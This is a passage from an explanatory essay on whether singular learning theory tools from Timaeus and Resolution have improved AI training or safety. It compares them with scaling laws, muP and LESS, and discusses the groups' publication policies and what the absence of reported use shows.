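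Other recent papers use less of SLT than their references to it might suggest. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) uses half the number of active weights in place of the learning coefficient, and acknowledges that this value may be far too high. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) cites SLT as a motivation for studying regions of low loss, but uses other methods to test its assumption about how those regions connect. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) extends the measurements to scientific data. Counting citations would therefore overstate how much SLT has contributed to better training.

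### Theory that engineers did adopt

Other research on how networks learn has had clear effects on training. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted such laws to more than 400 models. They concluded that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion, and that existing models were too large for the amount of data they had seen. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same amount of training computation, and its smaller size also made it much cheaper to run. OpenAI later reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

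Unlike scaling laws, which are patterns in data, the method known as μP came from mathematical theory. A network's best learning rate normally changes as the network gets wider, so the best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues analyzed what happens as the width grows without limit, and worked out how to rescale each layer's settings so that the best values stay the same as the network widens. With the common optimizer Adam, for instance, a network 32 times as wide should use a learning rate 1/32 as large for its hidden layers. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took about 7 percent as much computation as training the large model.

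The closest comparison with susceptibilities is LESS, a method of selecting fine-tuning data that Xia and colleagues published in 2024. It compares the gradient of each candidate example (the direction in which training on that example would move the weights) with the gradients of a few examples from the target task. LESS first compresses the gradients to save memory and computation. Models trained on the 5 percent of the data it selected often did better than models trained on all the data. It is not publicly known whether the leading companies use LESS, but other researchers have competed to make this kind of data selection more efficient in practice. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) reuses old gradients instead of recalculating them, and *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) avoids computing influence functions and still outperforms leading selection methods in most of its tests.

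| Method | What a developer gets | Computation needed | Largest model in the tests described here | Aimed at loss or benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Model size and amount of data | Many smaller training runs | GPT-4 | Yes |
| μP | Learning rate and other settings | Tuning a small model | 6.7 billion parameters | Yes |
| LESS | A small set of fine-tuning data | A gradient for every candidate example | 13 billion parameters | Yes |
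| Free energy (Munn and Wei) | A checkpoint to fine-tune | Sampling around each checkpoint | ResNet-18 | Yes |
| LLC and compression (Urdshals and colleagues) | An indication of how far a model will compress | Sampling around each checkpoint | 6.9 billion parameters | No |
| Bayesian influence functions (Kreer and colleagues) | The influence of each example | About 2,000 forward passes per example | 14 million parameters, for accuracy | No |
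| Patterning (Wang and colleagues) | A weight for each example | About 2,000 GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model | 27 billion parameters, with weights from the smaller model | Yes |

The methods that engineers adopted also gave them a specific change to make. μP, for example, gives a learning rate, and an engineer can see within one run whether it lowers the loss. An LLC estimate describes a network, but someone still has to work out what to change.

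Patterning comes closest to having μP's advantages. It gives a weight for each training example, it can target a benchmark, and the weights partly carry over from one model to another, much as μP's settings do. But it has not been shown to clearly improve overall performance at an acceptable cost. If someone showed that example weights computed with a very small model improved a very large one, patterning would look much more like μP. An SLT-based theory that predicted the exponents of scaling laws would be even more valuable, but nobody has published one that developers can use.

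Simon and colleagues write that developmental interpretability seeks the same fundamental account of learning that they do, using different tools, and they see potential for sharing tools. An idea from SLT could then improve another theory that engineers already use, and this indirect spillover would be hard to trace.

### What the groups promised

When Timaeus launched in 2023, a commenter asked whether it would consider not publishing by default. Timaeus replied that this was already its policy. It decided project by project whether to publish, and judged that its priorities at the time posed no significant risk of advancing capabilities. It promised institutional arrangements by the end of the research sprint then underway, but no public description of them is readily available.

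Resolution reversed this default in 2026 and argues that open publication makes it easier to collaborate with other organizations. Its launch post does not explain who conducts its dual-use review or what would lead them to withhold a result. When it announced its grant, Resolution wrote that it would use its own processors for small and medium-sized experiments, with "no large training runs". This spending plan means that Resolution will not train a frontier model itself, but it does not limit what others do with the research.

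The groups have published a great deal. Timaeus released its DevInterp software, which Cullen and colleagues used for their grokking experiments. Wang and colleagues published the targets and training settings for their reward model, so a capabilities team could try the same procedure. But outsiders cannot verify what the groups held back, including whether a review has stopped any papers.

### What the lack of known use can show

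The leading companies keep most of their training methods secret, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that they do not use these tools. How weak it is depends on how likely such use would be to become public. If someone starts with a 10 percent estimate that some company has used SLT to improve its training, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such use would have become public, the absence of reports lowers the estimate only to about 8 percent.

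Published research is better evidence than the large companies' silence that the capabilities benefit has been small so far. Some developers of open models describe their data and training in detail, and academics have an incentive to report any method that beats a standard one. If the LLC or susceptibilities offered an easy improvement, someone outside the large companies would probably have demonstrated it. The published studies instead found measurements that correlated with something useful but saved no computation, or a method that improved one score but worsened another.

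There is just as little evidence that the work has been used for safety. There is no public case of a developer using these tools to stop a training run, delay a release or find a dangerous structure that other methods had missed. The UK AI Security Institute funded the compression study and put SLT on its research agenda, but that doesn't show that it relies on this research to judge models. The debiased reward model is the closest to a practical safety result, but no one has reported using it to train an assistant.

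Silence should count somewhat more heavily here, because companies have reasons to publicize their safety work and often describe it in the reports they release with new models. If we again start with a 10 percent chance that the work was used, but assume that safety use would have become public 60 percent of the time, hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 4 percent. Resolution's founders would also have had good reason to mention a success. They present SLT as one of the few alignment agendas that connect pure theory to practical applications in models with billions of parameters, but they do not claim that it has affected the training of frontier models.

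Some of the tools are also too new for their absence to mean much. Researchers have been able to estimate the LLC in large networks since 2023, so engineers and overseers have had about three years to find a use for it. The first practical test of patterning appeared only in September 2026, and a company that began experimenting with it that month might have nothing to report yet.
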